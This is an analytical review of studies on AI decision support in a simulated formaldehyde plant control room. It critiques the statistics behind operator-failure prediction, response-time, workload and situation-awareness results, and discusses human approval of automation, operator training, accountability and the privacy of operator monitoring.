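The system can also give no advice until the operator enters a value, then compare that value with the diagram's range. This would catch an error such as typing 56 m³/h instead of 5.6. The system should prompt for confirmation and let the operator proceed, because a value outside the range can be sensible. In the earlier tank example, 7.8 m³/h would work well for two minutes.

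Advising the supervisor makes most sense in the third scenario, where the supervisor is already involved and does not have to handle the alarm flood. But a supervisor who recommends a cooling temperature without watching the reactor may give advice that is already out of date.

The third scenario is also the strongest case for automatic action, since the reactor agent's settings change too often for a person to follow closely. When this happens, Abbas and colleagues see two options, either full automation or manual control without trying to match the exact values. Their proposed system would automate the recovery only after the operator agreed.

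If the system asked for approval of every setting, with a new value every ten seconds, the operator would face 90 requests in 15 minutes, which would defeat the purpose of decision support. It would be better for the system to ask for approval of a limited task, such as keeping the cooling water between 35°C and 45°C for the next five minutes, and to give the operator a button to stop it at any time.

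Another weakness of the proposal is that the system would offer to take over when it predicted that the operator was overloaded or about to fail, which is when the operator would be least able to judge the offer. The company could avoid this by having operators approve the limits before an upset, or by sending the offer to a supervisor.

Other industries face the same choice. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with the operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control for *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025). Railway companies are exploring two arrangements for rescheduling delayed trains. In one, the AI detects problems and changes the schedule automatically, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. In the other, the person and the AI both propose solutions and check each other's. Mussi and colleagues note that real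 examples of people and AI learning from each other in this way are still rare.

For the formaldehyde plant, the second arrangement suits the nitrogen faults, where the operator makes only a few adjustments and can check the result within about a minute. The reactor's cooling water is better suited to limited automatic control, provided the agent first proves reliable without an operator's involvement.

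### Predicting when an operator will fail

Abbas and colleagues propose a hidden Markov model to decide when the operator needs more help. The model assumes that the operator and plant are together in one of three hidden states, and infers which one from the process readings, the alarms and the operator's actions, such as opening procedures and switching controls to manual.

The model works by repeating two steps. First, it uses the probabilities of moving between states to predict the next state. Then it updates the prediction according to how likely the new observations are in each state. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two states, that an operator has a 10% chance of being in the "failing" state. Each minute, an operator who is coping has a 5% chance of moving into it, and nobody moves out. The predicted chance a minute later is:

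0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

If the operator then leaves several alarms unanswered, and this is four times as likely in the failing state, the probability rises to about 40%. The CISC model repeats the calculation every second.

Training does not label the states. Abbas and colleagues compared the model's output with the records of participants who had failed, and found that one state, number 2, corresponded to failure. They report 95.8% accuracy for the third scenario and say the model could predict failure "well in advance", though they give no average warning time.

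One of the published settings appears to make the model "left-to-right", so it can move forward through its states but not back. If failure is the last state, a warning could never clear after an operator recovered.

#### What the 95.8% means

Abbas and colleagues do not report testing their model on participants excluded from training. They also used a program to search for the best model settings. If they chose the settings and calculated the final score using data from the same people, the score is probably too high. A fair test would hold out whole participants, because one second of a person's data closely resembles the next.

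The text of the article also does not say how many participants failed, which makes the accuracy hard to interpret. The figure would fit 46 correct predictions out of 48 people. (It would also fit 23 out of 24.) Abbas and colleagues write that state 2 never appeared for participants who avoided a catastrophic failure. If this was true of everyone, both errors were missed failures, and the model's usefulness depends on how many failures there were:

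| Participants who failed, out of 48 | Share of failures the model caught | Accuracy of always predicting success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 92% |
| 8 | 75% | 83% |
| 16 | 88% | 67% |

Because there were only four failures, a model that never gave a warning would have been almost as accurate. Even if the 46 correct predictions out of 48 had come from new participants, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy would be about 86% to 99%.

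Predicting failure may also be easier than it sounds, because the inputs include process readings and the definition of failure includes an overheated reactor. A simple alarm on a rising reactor temperature might predict many of the same failures without any data about the operator. Abbas and colleagues report that the most important inputs were a mixture of process, alarm and operator data, but they do not compare the full model with one that uses only the plant's readings.

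#### The cost of false alarms

False alarms matter more in a working plant, where trained operators should fail less often than students. Suppose operators fail in 2% of upsets, and the model detects 95.8% of the failures but gives a false alarm in 4.2% of the successes. In 1,000 upsets, it would correctly warn about 19 of the 20 failures and wrongly warn about 41 of the 980 successes, so only about one warning in three would be right.

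Such warnings could still be useful if the response was mild. At these rates, acting on a warning is worthwhile if a false alarm does less than about half the harm that a correct warning prevents. A short message to check the reactor temperature would easily meet this condition, although during an alarm flood it would add to what the operator has to read. Taking control away from a competent operator might not meet it, because the handover could cause a mistake.

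If the system misses a failure, the supervisor gets no warning and may assume that the operator is coping and leave them to struggle alone.

Other models could do the same job. Amazu and colleagues used logistic regression to select the operator data that best predicted the outcome, then built a Bayesian network from those data. They chose the network partly because it can still make a prediction when some data are missing, as they would be at many plants. The researchers had earlier examined records from a gas company that logged its data in a way that made it difficult to measure operators' behaviour at all.

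### The safety argument in both directions

The main reason to have a person approve or carry out each action is that the models cover only a few faults. An operator may know things that are not in the influence diagram, such as that a colleague in the field has found a leaking pipe or that maintenance staff replaced a flow meter that morning. An operator can also decide that the situation makes no sense and shut the plant down.

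The opposing argument is that people who mostly approve good advice become worse at spotting bad advice. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle the most difficult situations with the least practice. People are also poor at monitoring a system that rarely goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

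Suppose the system's advice is wrong in 5% of upsets. An attentive operator rejects 80% of the wrong advice, while one who is out of practice rejects only 20%. Both also reject 2% of the right advice and do something worse instead:

| Who decides | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| System and attentive operator | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
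| System and unpractised operator | 4.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% |

In this example, the attentive operator reduces the number of wrong actions, but the results are slightly worse with the unpractised operator than with the system alone.

The better the system's advice, the harder it is for the operator to improve on it. If the system were wrong in only 1% of upsets, even the attentive operator would raise the total error rate to about 2.2%. But some errors cost more than others. Suppose following wrong advice destroys the tank, which costs $1 million, and rejecting right advice costs $20,000 in lost production. The expected loss per upset would be $10,000 for the system alone and about $2,400 with the attentive operator. Keeping a person in charge is therefore most valuable where the system's rare mistakes would be disastrous and the person has a realistic chance of noticing them.

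The same reasoning applies to choosing between the suggestion box and the full procedure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend the system mainly for upsets that leave no time for the full procedure. Otherwise, they want operators to use the full procedure, because participants with the system scored lower on one measure of situation awareness. Following this recommendation would preserve some practice, but operators need a way to tell how much time they have.

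### What real oversight requires

Power grid operators have a useful method for this. Mussi and colleagues describe the "last time to decide", which is the deadline for an effect minus the time the action takes to work. In the tank with 10 m³ of gas at 100,000 Pa, the pressure reaches the danger threshold after about five minutes without nitrogen. The backup supply takes two minutes to start, so the last time to decide is:

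5 − 2 = 3 minutes

Halving the pump's flow immediately would delay the threshold to about ten minutes and the deadline for deciding to about eight. The operator would have five more minutes to troubleshoot, but some production would be lost. A countdown on the screen could show whether there is time for the full procedure. It should end well before the true limit, to leave time for a second attempt if the first diagnosis is wrong.

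An operator also needs information that does not come from the system under review. The mimic shows many of the same sensor readings that the models use, so the operator cannot detect a stuck sensor from it if every reading on the screen comes from that sensor. A different kind of measurement can reveal the fault, such as a steady tank pressure that is inconsistent with the reading from a stuck flow meter. A field operator can also read a local gauge and report by radio.

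Operators need regular practice without the suggestion box to stay competent. Bainbridge suggested that they take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where this is impractical, practise on a simulator. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies as well as responses to particular alarms. For the CISC plant, a drill could include a fault that is missing from the diagram and a suggestion box that displays the wrong cause with high confidence. Mussi and colleagues add that people stay motivated to work with AI when they have meaningful tasks, some autonomy and timely feedback, little of which operators get from clicking an acknowledgement button.

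Finally, the operator must have the power to refuse, which means being able to switch to manual control, stop an automatic action or shut down a section without first needing approval from the system or a manager. A refusal also cannot automatically count as a mistake. Abbas and colleagues counted departures from the agent's suggestions as errors, which was convenient for research, but an employer who assessed staff that way would teach them to obey the system.

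### Accountability and privacy

Abbas and colleagues leave accountability to future research. The simple answer is that the operator is responsible because they make the final decision. Mussi and colleagues explain that power grid rules name a lead operator in advance, so everyone knows who decides when several control centres are involved. A chemical plant needs the same clarity about whether operators or supervisors decide.

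Knowing who made the decision does not settle who was at fault. If an operator acts on the mistaken first diagnosis in the second scenario, the log records only that they acknowledged the suggestion. This click proves little, since the button was blinking and the operator may have lacked the time or information to reject the advice. Engineers chose which faults to model and managers decided how much training to provide, so each should answer for the part they controlled.

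A fair investigation would need a record of what the operator could have known. For each suggestion, the system should save the sensor readings, the probability of each possible fault, the recommended range, the agent's value and the exact text on the screen. It should save the agent's value even if that value failed the interval check, because the operator never saw this sign of disagreement.

Predicting an operator's failure creates a more personal record. The CISC researchers collected heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements from consenting volunteers. Amazu and colleagues argue that wearable sensors are too intrusive for daily work and prefer data that the control system already records. Using this data avoids the discomfort of sensors, but it also makes monitoring easier to extend and harder to notice, because the system logs every click for the whole shift and the operator has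 no device to take off.

The predictions could also be unfair. The volunteers in the full trial were mostly students, with an average age of 25. An experienced operator may open several procedures to check a diagnosis, while a student may do so out of confusion. A model trained mainly on students could wrongly predict failure when an operator is being careful. If managers used such predictions in performance reviews, operators would have a reason to open fewer procedures and acknowledge alarms faster, which would make both the plant and the predictions less reliable.

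Abbas and colleagues recognize that telling a supervisor about an operator's state raises ethical questions. One reasonable rule is to warn the operator first and inform the supervisor only if the danger to the plant continues. The message to the supervisor could be "Reactor section needs assistance", with no score for the operator. The company could keep the technical record for accident investigations but delete predictions about the operator after a few days, unless they triggered an intervention. Operators should know these rules before monitoring begins and be able to see and challenge any prediction the company keeps.

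## Testing the system with people: design, speed and recovery

The CISC researchers tested the system with 92 people on the simulated plant. In the two nitrogen scenarios, participants who received its advice took their first action about three minutes sooner, on average, than participants who had only on-screen procedures. However, the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

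### Participants and groups

The participants were 56 men and 36 women aged 21 to 61, most of them master's students in chemical engineering at Politecnico di Torino. According to Amazu and colleagues, the researchers trained them on the day of the test, and an instructor rated how well each person could change a value, acknowledge an alarm or find a procedure. Each participant then handled all three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each, with breaks of about ten minutes for rest and questionnaires. The simulator logged the plant's state, the alarms and the participant's actions.

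The four groups had different kinds of support:

| Group | Alarm prioritization | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | paper | no |
| 2 | yes | paper | no |
| 3 | yes | screen | no |
| 4 | yes | screen | yes |

Each group differs from the one before it in a single feature, so comparing groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the advice. The comparison applies only to people who already have procedures on a screen. People who use paper procedures might gain more from the suggestion box.

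Group 3 had 23 people and group 4 had 25. (The 2024 paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues calls them groups 1 and 2.) On a scale of 1 to 5, both groups rated their familiarity with the industry at 3 and with control rooms at 2, on average. Their experience was therefore similar, but the data article does not say whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random. If they did not, one group could have had more people who were quick with simulators, which these ratings would not show.

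The data article also does not mention varying the order of the scenarios. If everyone began with the first nitrogen fault, they had some practice before the second. Between the two faults, the average reaction time fell from 107 to 63 seconds with advice, but hardly changed without it, from 276 to 267 seconds. Participants may have been learning to use the box, or the box may have been better suited to the second fault.

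The timing of questions could also have directly affected the groups' speed. The researchers interrupted participants to ask about their awareness of the plant, mainly at the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, but in the group with AI advice they asked right after specific actions. A question at a set time could come before an action and delay it, which a question asked after the action could not do.

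### How much sooner people acted

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured two times. Reaction time is how long a participant took to make the first change, such as switching the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual. Response time is how long they took to complete the correction, such as setting the valve to the right flow. The table gives the averages in seconds, with the standard deviation after each ±:

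| Scenario and measure | Without advice | With advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reaction | 276 ± 46 | 107 ± 131 | 0.00 |
| 1, response | 339 ± 150 | 259 ± 170 | 0.07 |
| 2, reaction | 267 ± 80 | 63 ± 84 | 0.00 |
| 2, response | 361 ± 103 | 155 ± 169 | 0.00 |
| 3, reaction | 190 ± 117 | 117 ± 56 | 0.14 |
| 3, response | 788 ± 208 | 680 ± 226 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect. A printed value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.

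The paper gives no unit for the times, but they must be seconds. The longest average is 788, which fits within a scenario of 900 to 1,080 seconds but would be 13 hours if the unit were minutes. The simulator's logs also record duration in seconds.

The effect on reaction time in the nitrogen scenarios is large. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved, calculated from the printed averages and spreads, is roughly 110 to 230 seconds in the first scenario and 155 to 250 in the second. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the time-based measures differed significantly in both scenarios, but the difference in response time in the first has a p-value of 0.07, above their threshold of 0.05.

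For the reactor fault, the strength of the evidence that advice shortened reaction time depends on the statistical test. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, would give a p-value of about 0.01. The researchers used a rank-sum test, which compares only the order of the times, and got 0.14. A few very slow participants in the group without advice could explain the disagreement, because they would raise that group's average a lot but have less effect on the ranking. If so, the advice saved the typical participant much less than the 73-second difference between the averages.

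In the nitrogen scenarios, the standard deviation of the reaction times with advice is larger than the average, which usually means that most people were very fast and a few were slow. For example, if 18 people reacted in 40 seconds and five in 348, the average would be 107 and the standard deviation 130, almost exactly as in the first scenario. The slow participants may have ignored the box. In their journal article, Abbas and colleagues report that some participants with the AI advice used only the full procedures, and that these tended to be people more familiar with the industry. An average saving of 169 seconds could therefore mean that most participants saved more than that and the rest saved nothing.

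#### When the clock starts

The paper does not define when timing starts, which matters because the box can identify a fault before the first alarm. An operator who acts on this early warning has had more time than one who waits for the alarm. Abbas and colleagues interpret the shorter times as faster processing of information, but operators would also act sooner if they received the same information earlier and processed it at the same speed.

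The existing logs could help separate these explanations. They record each recommendation and whether the participant accepted it, so the researchers could measure the time from when a recommendation appeared to the participant's first action. For the group without advice, they could measure from the alarm. They could then report the head start and the reaction time separately.

#### Why the time saved shrank in the first scenario

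In the first scenario, the group with advice started 169 seconds sooner than the group without it, but finished only 80 seconds sooner. After the first action, the group with advice took 152 seconds to complete the correction, compared with 63 seconds for the other group.

This may be a problem or a sign of careful control, depending on how response time is defined. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe it as the time taken to set the valve to the correct value. Abbas and colleagues define it as the time of the last control action in the expected part of the plant. By that definition, a participant who sets a good flow after one minute and fine-tunes it after four has a response time of four minutes.

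The second definition causes more trouble in the reactor scenario, where the participant is supposed to keep adjusting the cooling until the eighteenth minute. A last action at 680 seconds instead of 788 could mean the reactor became stable sooner or the participant gave up sooner.

#### How many people the averages describe

Mietkiewicz and colleagues say they analysed the performance of 21 people in each group, but the averages suggest a different number. The simulator's time step is one second, so each time should be a whole number of seconds, and so should the sum of 21 times. Multiplying the printed average of 276.30 by 21 gives 5,802.3, which is too far from a whole number for rounding to explain. A group of 23 would fit, because 6,355 / 23 rounds to 276.30.

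Eight of the 12 averages cannot have come from 21 whole numbers, but 11 are consistent with 23. The exception is the reaction time with advice in the third (reactor) scenario, which is consistent with 21. The table therefore probably describes 23 people per group, with two missing from the advice group in that scenario. The discrepancy is small, but it can matter in a group this size. If the two left because their reactor had overheated, excluding them would make the advice look better than it was. The paper does not explain who is missing or why.

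### What "optimal", "good" and "poor" mean

The paper's third measure, overall performance, ranks participants by how long they took to clear the low-pressure alarm. It rates those up to the 25th percentile "optimal", those from there up to the 50th "good", and the rest "poor". People who fixed the fault before the alarm also receive a rating.

The group with advice did better in the first scenario (p = 0.00) and slightly better in the second (p = 0.05). There was no sign of a difference in the third (p = 1.00).

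These labels describe speed relative to the other participants, not whether the plant was safe. If all the participants had cleared the alarm within two minutes and every tank had survived, about half would still count as "poor", and if they had all been dangerously slow, about a quarter would still count as "optimal". The labels also depend on who took part. If experienced operators replaced the slowest students, someone rated "good" could be rated "poor" for the same performance.

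Overall performance is therefore closely related to the other two measures. Someone who acts sooner will usually clear the alarm sooner, so the three results are not independent evidence for the system. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also write that success rates improved, but they report only times and these rankings, not how many tanks or reactors stayed safe.

Testing three measures in three scenarios also takes nine tests. If the advice had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 37%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0056. The four results printed as 0.00 would meet this threshold: reaction time in both nitrogen scenarios, response time in the second, and overall performance in the first. The difference in overall performance in the second scenario would not meet it.

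### Why faster action is not the same as a safer plant

An action makes an accident less likely only if it is the right one and comes before a deadline that the operator would otherwise have missed. The averages in the first scenario show how much this depends on the tank. Suppose the nitrogen stops at a pressure of 101,300 Pa while the pump keeps running normally, and the operator corrects the flow after the average response time:

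| Gas in the tank | Pressure after 339 s (without advice) | Pressure after 259 s (with advice) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m³ | 97,600 Pa | 98,500 Pa |
| 100 m³ | 100,900 Pa | 101,000 Pa |

All four pressures are above the danger threshold of 96,800 Pa. The time saved gives the operator more margin in the first tank and makes almost no difference in the second.

The slowest participants matter most for safety. The pressure in the 10 m³ tank reaches the threshold after about seven minutes, so the useful figure is how many participants took longer than that. A group could respond faster on average and still have more late responses. With advice, the average response was shorter but the spread was larger (170 seconds compared with 150), so the printed figures don't rule out more late responses with advice.

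A fast first action can also be the wrong one. In the second scenario, the system recommends switching the nitrogen valve to manual until it corrects its first diagnosis, but this switch does not help the tank. The definition of reaction time depends on the scenario's first task and uses the switch to manual as its example. If the researchers also counted that switch in the second scenario, the 63-second average may partly reflect how quickly people followed a mistaken diagnosis. Response time is better evidence that the advice helped in that scenario, if it measures the switch to the backup supply or the slowing of the pump.

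### What happened to the plant

Abbas and colleagues used two measures that are more directly related to safety. The first, recovery status, is "optimal" if the participant handled the fault without an alarm, "good" if they cleared the alarm after it sounded and "poor" if they failed to clear it. The second, consequence, is the final outcome for the plant: it stayed safe, air entered the tank, the plant shut down or the reactor overheated.

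In their preprint of February 2024, Abbas and colleagues describe both measures as nearly the same for the two groups. In the journal version of September 2024, they say this only of the consequence and leave recovery status out of the comparison. The group that received advice also had fewer alarms, which suggests that the plant spent less time outside its normal limits. This is a benefit for an operator, but it did not lead to a clear difference in how the scenarios ended.

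The similar averages could still hide opposite effects, because Abbas and colleagues combined each participant's results from the three scenarios into one value. Suppose, with invented figures, that the advice made failures less common in the nitrogen scenarios and more common in the reactor scenario:

| Scenario | Failures without advice | Failures with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
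| 3 | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 23% | 23% |

The averages are identical, but a plant manager should use the system for the nitrogen faults and turn it off for the reactor.

There is some evidence of such a pattern. Abbas and colleagues report that participants with advice became less accurate during the alarm flood and had difficulty recovering the plant and following the agent's values precisely. In the journal version, they separate the critical alarm from the alarm flood and conclude that failure becomes more likely when the situation is too complex for the operator to follow the recommendations. However, the reactor scenario is also the hardest one without advice. Showing that the advice caused failures would require comparing how many reactors overheated in each group, and the text does not give those counts.

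The trial was also too small to show that the groups were equally safe. If the advice cut failures in one scenario from 30% to 15%, a comparison of about 24 people per group would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting the difference. The nearly equal consequences are therefore weak evidence against either a benefit or a moderate harm.

### The conflict over overall performance

The preprint by Abbas and colleagues contradicts itself about which group performed better. In its description of the main plot, the group without advice had higher overall performance, but in its discussion, the group with advice did better. The journal version changes the description of the plot to agree with the discussion and does not explain the change.

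The most likely cause is how the researchers numbered the categories. If "optimal" is 1, "good" is 2 and "poor" is 3, a higher number means worse performance. The group without advice would then have both the higher bar on the plot and the worse result, and both statements in the preprint would be correct apart from the misleading word "performance". If "optimal" is 3, the two statements conflict.

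Neither version gives the numeric code. The data article lists the variables in the simulator's log, but overall performance is not one of them because the researchers calculated it afterwards.

The journal version gives mixed evidence about whether a higher overall performance score is better or worse. Participants' eye movement speed correlates positively with both recovery time and overall performance, which fits a scale where higher scores mean slower and therefore worse performance. This is weak evidence, because two variables can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. Elsewhere, the article associates higher overall performance with faster recovery and fewer alarms, which fits the opposite scale unless "higher" there means "better".

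Both versions base overall performance on recovery time, and both report that it was shorter with advice. A group that recovers faster should usually rank better, so the journal version probably has the direction right. Abbas and colleagues have published the processed dataset, so anyone could settle this by checking whether the fastest participants have a 1 or a 3.

Even then, the result would add little, because it would confirm only that people with advice cleared the alarm sooner. According to the plot description, overall performance reflects how correctly the participant stabilized the system, but a percentile of recovery time cannot measure correctness.

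The accuracy measure has a similar problem. Abbas and colleagues define it as the mean squared error between the participant's setting and the fixed value in the procedure manual. A higher value should therefore mean lower accuracy, yet they interpret the higher value with advice as greater accuracy. They may have reversed the scale before plotting it. The fixed value is also a questionable standard, because the right nitrogen flow depends on the state of the tank. A participant who followed good advice could move away from the manual's value and be scored as less accurate.

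### What the missing groups would have shown

Comparing groups 3 and 4 measures the combined effect of everything in the suggestion box. No group had the influence diagram's diagnosis and range without the learned controller's number, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of that number.

The trial's largest and clearest benefit, shorter reaction times, probably didn't come from the learned controller, because switching a valve from automatic to manual doesn't require an exact flow. The controller's suggested flow could affect only the next step, choosing a setting. In the first scenario, where the controller suggested 5.6 m³/h, the improvement in response time was uncertain.

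Abbas and colleagues compare individuals within the advice group. Participant 21, who followed the diagnosis and steps without concentrating on the exact values, recovered faster and performed better overall than participant 24, who also used the values. In another pair, participant 96 used the exact values and did better than participant 37, who checked the advice against the full procedures. Each comparison involves only two people, and the participants chose their own way of working. Participant 21 also rated their familiarity with the industry at 1, compared with 3 for participant 24. The cases help to show how people used the box, but they cannot isolate the effect of the exact values.

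The published accounts also report no scenario in which the researchers deliberately gave wrong advice. The closest case is in the second scenario, where the system corrects its first diagnosis after ten seconds. That is barely enough time to read the advice and find the control, so this case cannot show whether someone would notice an error that lasted three minutes.

### A trial that would answer both questions

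A better trial would assign people at random to four groups. For a failed nitrogen controller, they would see:

| Group | Support on the screen | Nitrogen flow in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Full screen procedures | none |
| Range | The same, with diagnosis and short procedure | 4–7 m³/h |
| Midpoint | The same, with an exact value | 5.5 m³/h |
| Agent | The same, with the agent's value if it passes the interval check | 5.6 m³/h |

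Comparing the range and midpoint groups would show whether people benefit from any exact number, and comparing the midpoint and agent groups would show whether it needs to come from a learned controller. Because 5.5 and 5.6 are almost the same, at least half the upsets should involve the reactor, where the agent's value changes constantly and the midpoint may be a poor setting.

Each participant would handle five upsets in varied order, four with correct advice and one with a wrong diagnosis. In the upset with the wrong diagnosis, the primary nitrogen supply would fail, but the box would show the control valve as the cause throughout. This upset should come third or later, so that participants can see good advice from the system first. The procedures group would face the same fault at the same point, without the misleading box. A sixth upset could combine a correct diagnosis with a bad number,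 such as a flow of 4.0 m³/h, which passes the interval check but may barely raise the pressure.

The main outcome should be whether the plant crosses a limit that the researchers set in advance, such as 96,800 Pa in the tank or the very-high-temperature alarm in the reactor. They should also record:

- the time each variable spends outside its safe band
- the time from the start of the fault to the first correct action, with wrong actions counted separately
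- lost production, and whether any shutdown was a deliberate precaution or the result of losing control

The analysis should include every participant who starts an upset scenario, even those who fail early. The researchers should ask their questions at the same times in every group, and whoever judges the outcomes from the logs should not know which group each participant was in.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 30% to 15%, the trial would need about 120 people per group if each handled one upset. Four upsets per person provide more data, though less than four separate people would because one person's results resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the requirement becomes:

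120 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 48 people per group

That makes 192 people, about twice as many as in the CISC experiment.

The learned controller's contribution will probably be smaller and harder to detect. If the range alone cut failures to 15% and the agent's number cut them to 10%, the trial would need about 275 people per group. Time outside the safe band is a more sensitive measure, because it distinguishes a brief excursion from a long one even if neither causes an accident. With 48 people per group, the trial could detect a difference in this time of a little over a third of the standard deviation between individual runs.

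The two kinds of upset would also show how reliable the system has to be. Suppose that 30% of upsets end in failure with procedures alone, 15% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. If a share *w* of the advice is wrong, the failure rate with the system is:

15% × (1 − w) + 60% × w

This equals 30% when *w* is one third, so the system would reduce failures if its advice was wrong in fewer than one in three upsets. If wrong advice led to failure 90% of the time, the limit would be one in five.

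## Measuring workload, situation awareness and reliance

Besides speed and recovery, the CISC researchers measured how hard participants found the work and how well they understood the plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the advice reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, possibly because participants relied on it too much. However, the data do not show a clear change in overall workload. The drop in awareness appears in only one of two measures, and the researchers asked the two groups different questions for that measure.

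### What each instrument records

| Instrument | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Ratings of workload after each scenario | Short peaks that the person has forgotten by the end |
| SART | Ratings of one's own awareness after each scenario | Anything the person failed to notice |
| SPAM | Spoken answers during the scenario | Knowledge that the questions do not cover |
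| Heart rate | Beats per minute, from a watch | The cause of a change, such as stress or movement |
| Skin conductance | Sweat gland activity, from the same watch | Whether the person is alarmed or just interested |
| Eye tracking | Gaze, eye movements and pupil size | Whether the person understood what they saw |

In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The index is the average of the six ratings, so it can hide a change in one of them. If frustration falls by 12 points on a 100-point scale and nothing else changes, the index falls by only 2. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula with a square root over the average, which changes the size of the scores but not their order.

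The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) combines ten ratings into one score:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Understanding covers the quantity and quality of the information and the person's familiarity with the situation. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation is. Supply is the attention the person can give it.

Because the score subtracts demand, it can rise when a task feels easier. Suppose a participant without advice totals 15 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply, while a participant with advice totals 11, 9 and 18. Both score 20 overall, although the participant with advice scores lower on understanding.

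In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), a researcher asks operators questions aloud while the plant keeps running, so the answers depend less on memory and on operators' opinions of themselves. However, answering takes attention away from the plant, and the score depends on the question and on who marks the answer.

### Workload ratings

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the NASA-TLX ratings of the groups with and without advice, using two statistical tests:

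| Rating | p-value, t-test | p-value, rank-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Physical demand | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Time pressure | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Performance | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Effort | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Frustration | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Overall index | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Only frustration differed significantly, and it was lower with advice. Neither frustration result remains significant after correction for seven comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007.

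The rank-sum p-values also look too small. None of the 17 for NASA-TLX and SART is above 0.5, although about half should be if the groups do not differ. Many are close to half the t-test p-value, so the software may have reported half of the usual two-sided p-value. If so, the correct rank-sum p-value is about 0.04 for frustration and about 0.42 for the overall index.

These results do not prove that workload was the same. With groups of 23 and 25 people, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.8 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Such a reduction is plausible because the rule-based aid that Hsieh and colleagues tested for nuclear control rooms reduced mental workload.

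Mietkiewicz and colleagues go too far when they describe a "noticeable reduction in workload" in their discussion, because their results section describes the overall workload as uniform across the groups. The ratings support a narrower claim, that people with advice may have felt less frustrated.

The average may also hide a difference between easy and hard upsets. In the journal version of their analysis, Abbas and colleagues report that the group with advice had a lower average workload, but that its workload rose and its accuracy fell during the alarm flood. The advice may have contributed to this, because participants had to follow a changing cooling temperature while alarms kept arriving.

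However, the reactor fault was the hardest scenario for everyone. It also always came last, because Amazu and colleagues ordered the scenarios by assumed difficulty, so fatigue may explain part of the rise. Comparing the increase in the two groups would show how much the advice added. If it added a lot, the system would help operators least when they were busiest.

### Heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements

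Mietkiewicz and colleagues also cite a lower average heart rate in the group with advice as evidence of reduced workload. The difference was borderline, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.09, and came from only 14 people without advice and 17 with it. Skin temperature and skin conductance showed no significant difference. Correcting for the three measures would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, which the heart rate result would not meet.

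The comparison used raw heart rates, a limitation that Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge. Some people have a much faster resting pulse than others. Assuming resting rates have a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, two groups of this size could easily differ by up to 7 beats per minute by chance. Subtracting each person's heart rate in the quiet minutes before the first alarm would remove much of this variation.

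The watch's other readings do not support the idea that the group was calmer. Abbas and colleagues report that skin conductance and temperature were higher with advice, and higher conductance usually indicates more arousal. They suggest that heart rate was lower because the parasympathetic nervous system was less active, but parasympathetic nerves slow the heart, so less activity would make it beat faster. The simplest explanation is that the differences between the groups were mostly due to chance.

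The eye-tracking results are also ambiguous. People given advice looked at each point for longer, made smaller and slower eye movements, and had smaller pupils. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as more focused work on a less demanding task, but they note that a long look can mean deep processing, interest or confusion. Pupils also shrink in bright light, so looking at a brighter part of the screen could have the same effect as an easier task.

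Measurements of saccades, the eye's quick jumps, are especially rough because the glasses took a reading only every 20 milliseconds. A 40-millisecond saccade covers just two or three readings, too few to measure its speed or duration accurately.

### Different SPAM questions for the two groups

The researchers asked SPAM questions at three points in each scenario. The questions that Amazu and colleagues print are different for the group with AI advice at two of those points. The p-values below come from Mietkiewicz and colleagues, whose labels for the results (monitoring, planning and intervention) match these points:

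| Point in the scenario | Question without AI advice | Question with AI advice | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the alarm | Which alarm needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI support system about? | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Planning a response | Why did the alarm go off, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? | 0.14 and 0.09 |
| After acting | What will change in the system, and why? | The same question | 0.00 and 0.00 |

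The group with advice scored lower at all three points, although the difference in planning was not significant. Its overall SPAM index was also significantly lower (0.00 in both tests).

The researchers scored each answer from 1 (very low awareness) to 5 (high awareness). To score well on the first two questions, participants without advice had to understand the alarms, while those with advice had to understand the suggestion. Someone could describe the suggestion perfectly without knowing why the pressure was falling, or understand the tank well but describe the AI system vaguely. Scores from the two groups are therefore not equivalent.

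The best evidence for a real loss of awareness comes from the question about what would change in the plant, because everyone got the same wording. The group with advice did significantly worse on it, as one would expect of people who entered a nitrogen flow of 5.6 m³/h because the box recommended it, without working out how it would affect the pressure.

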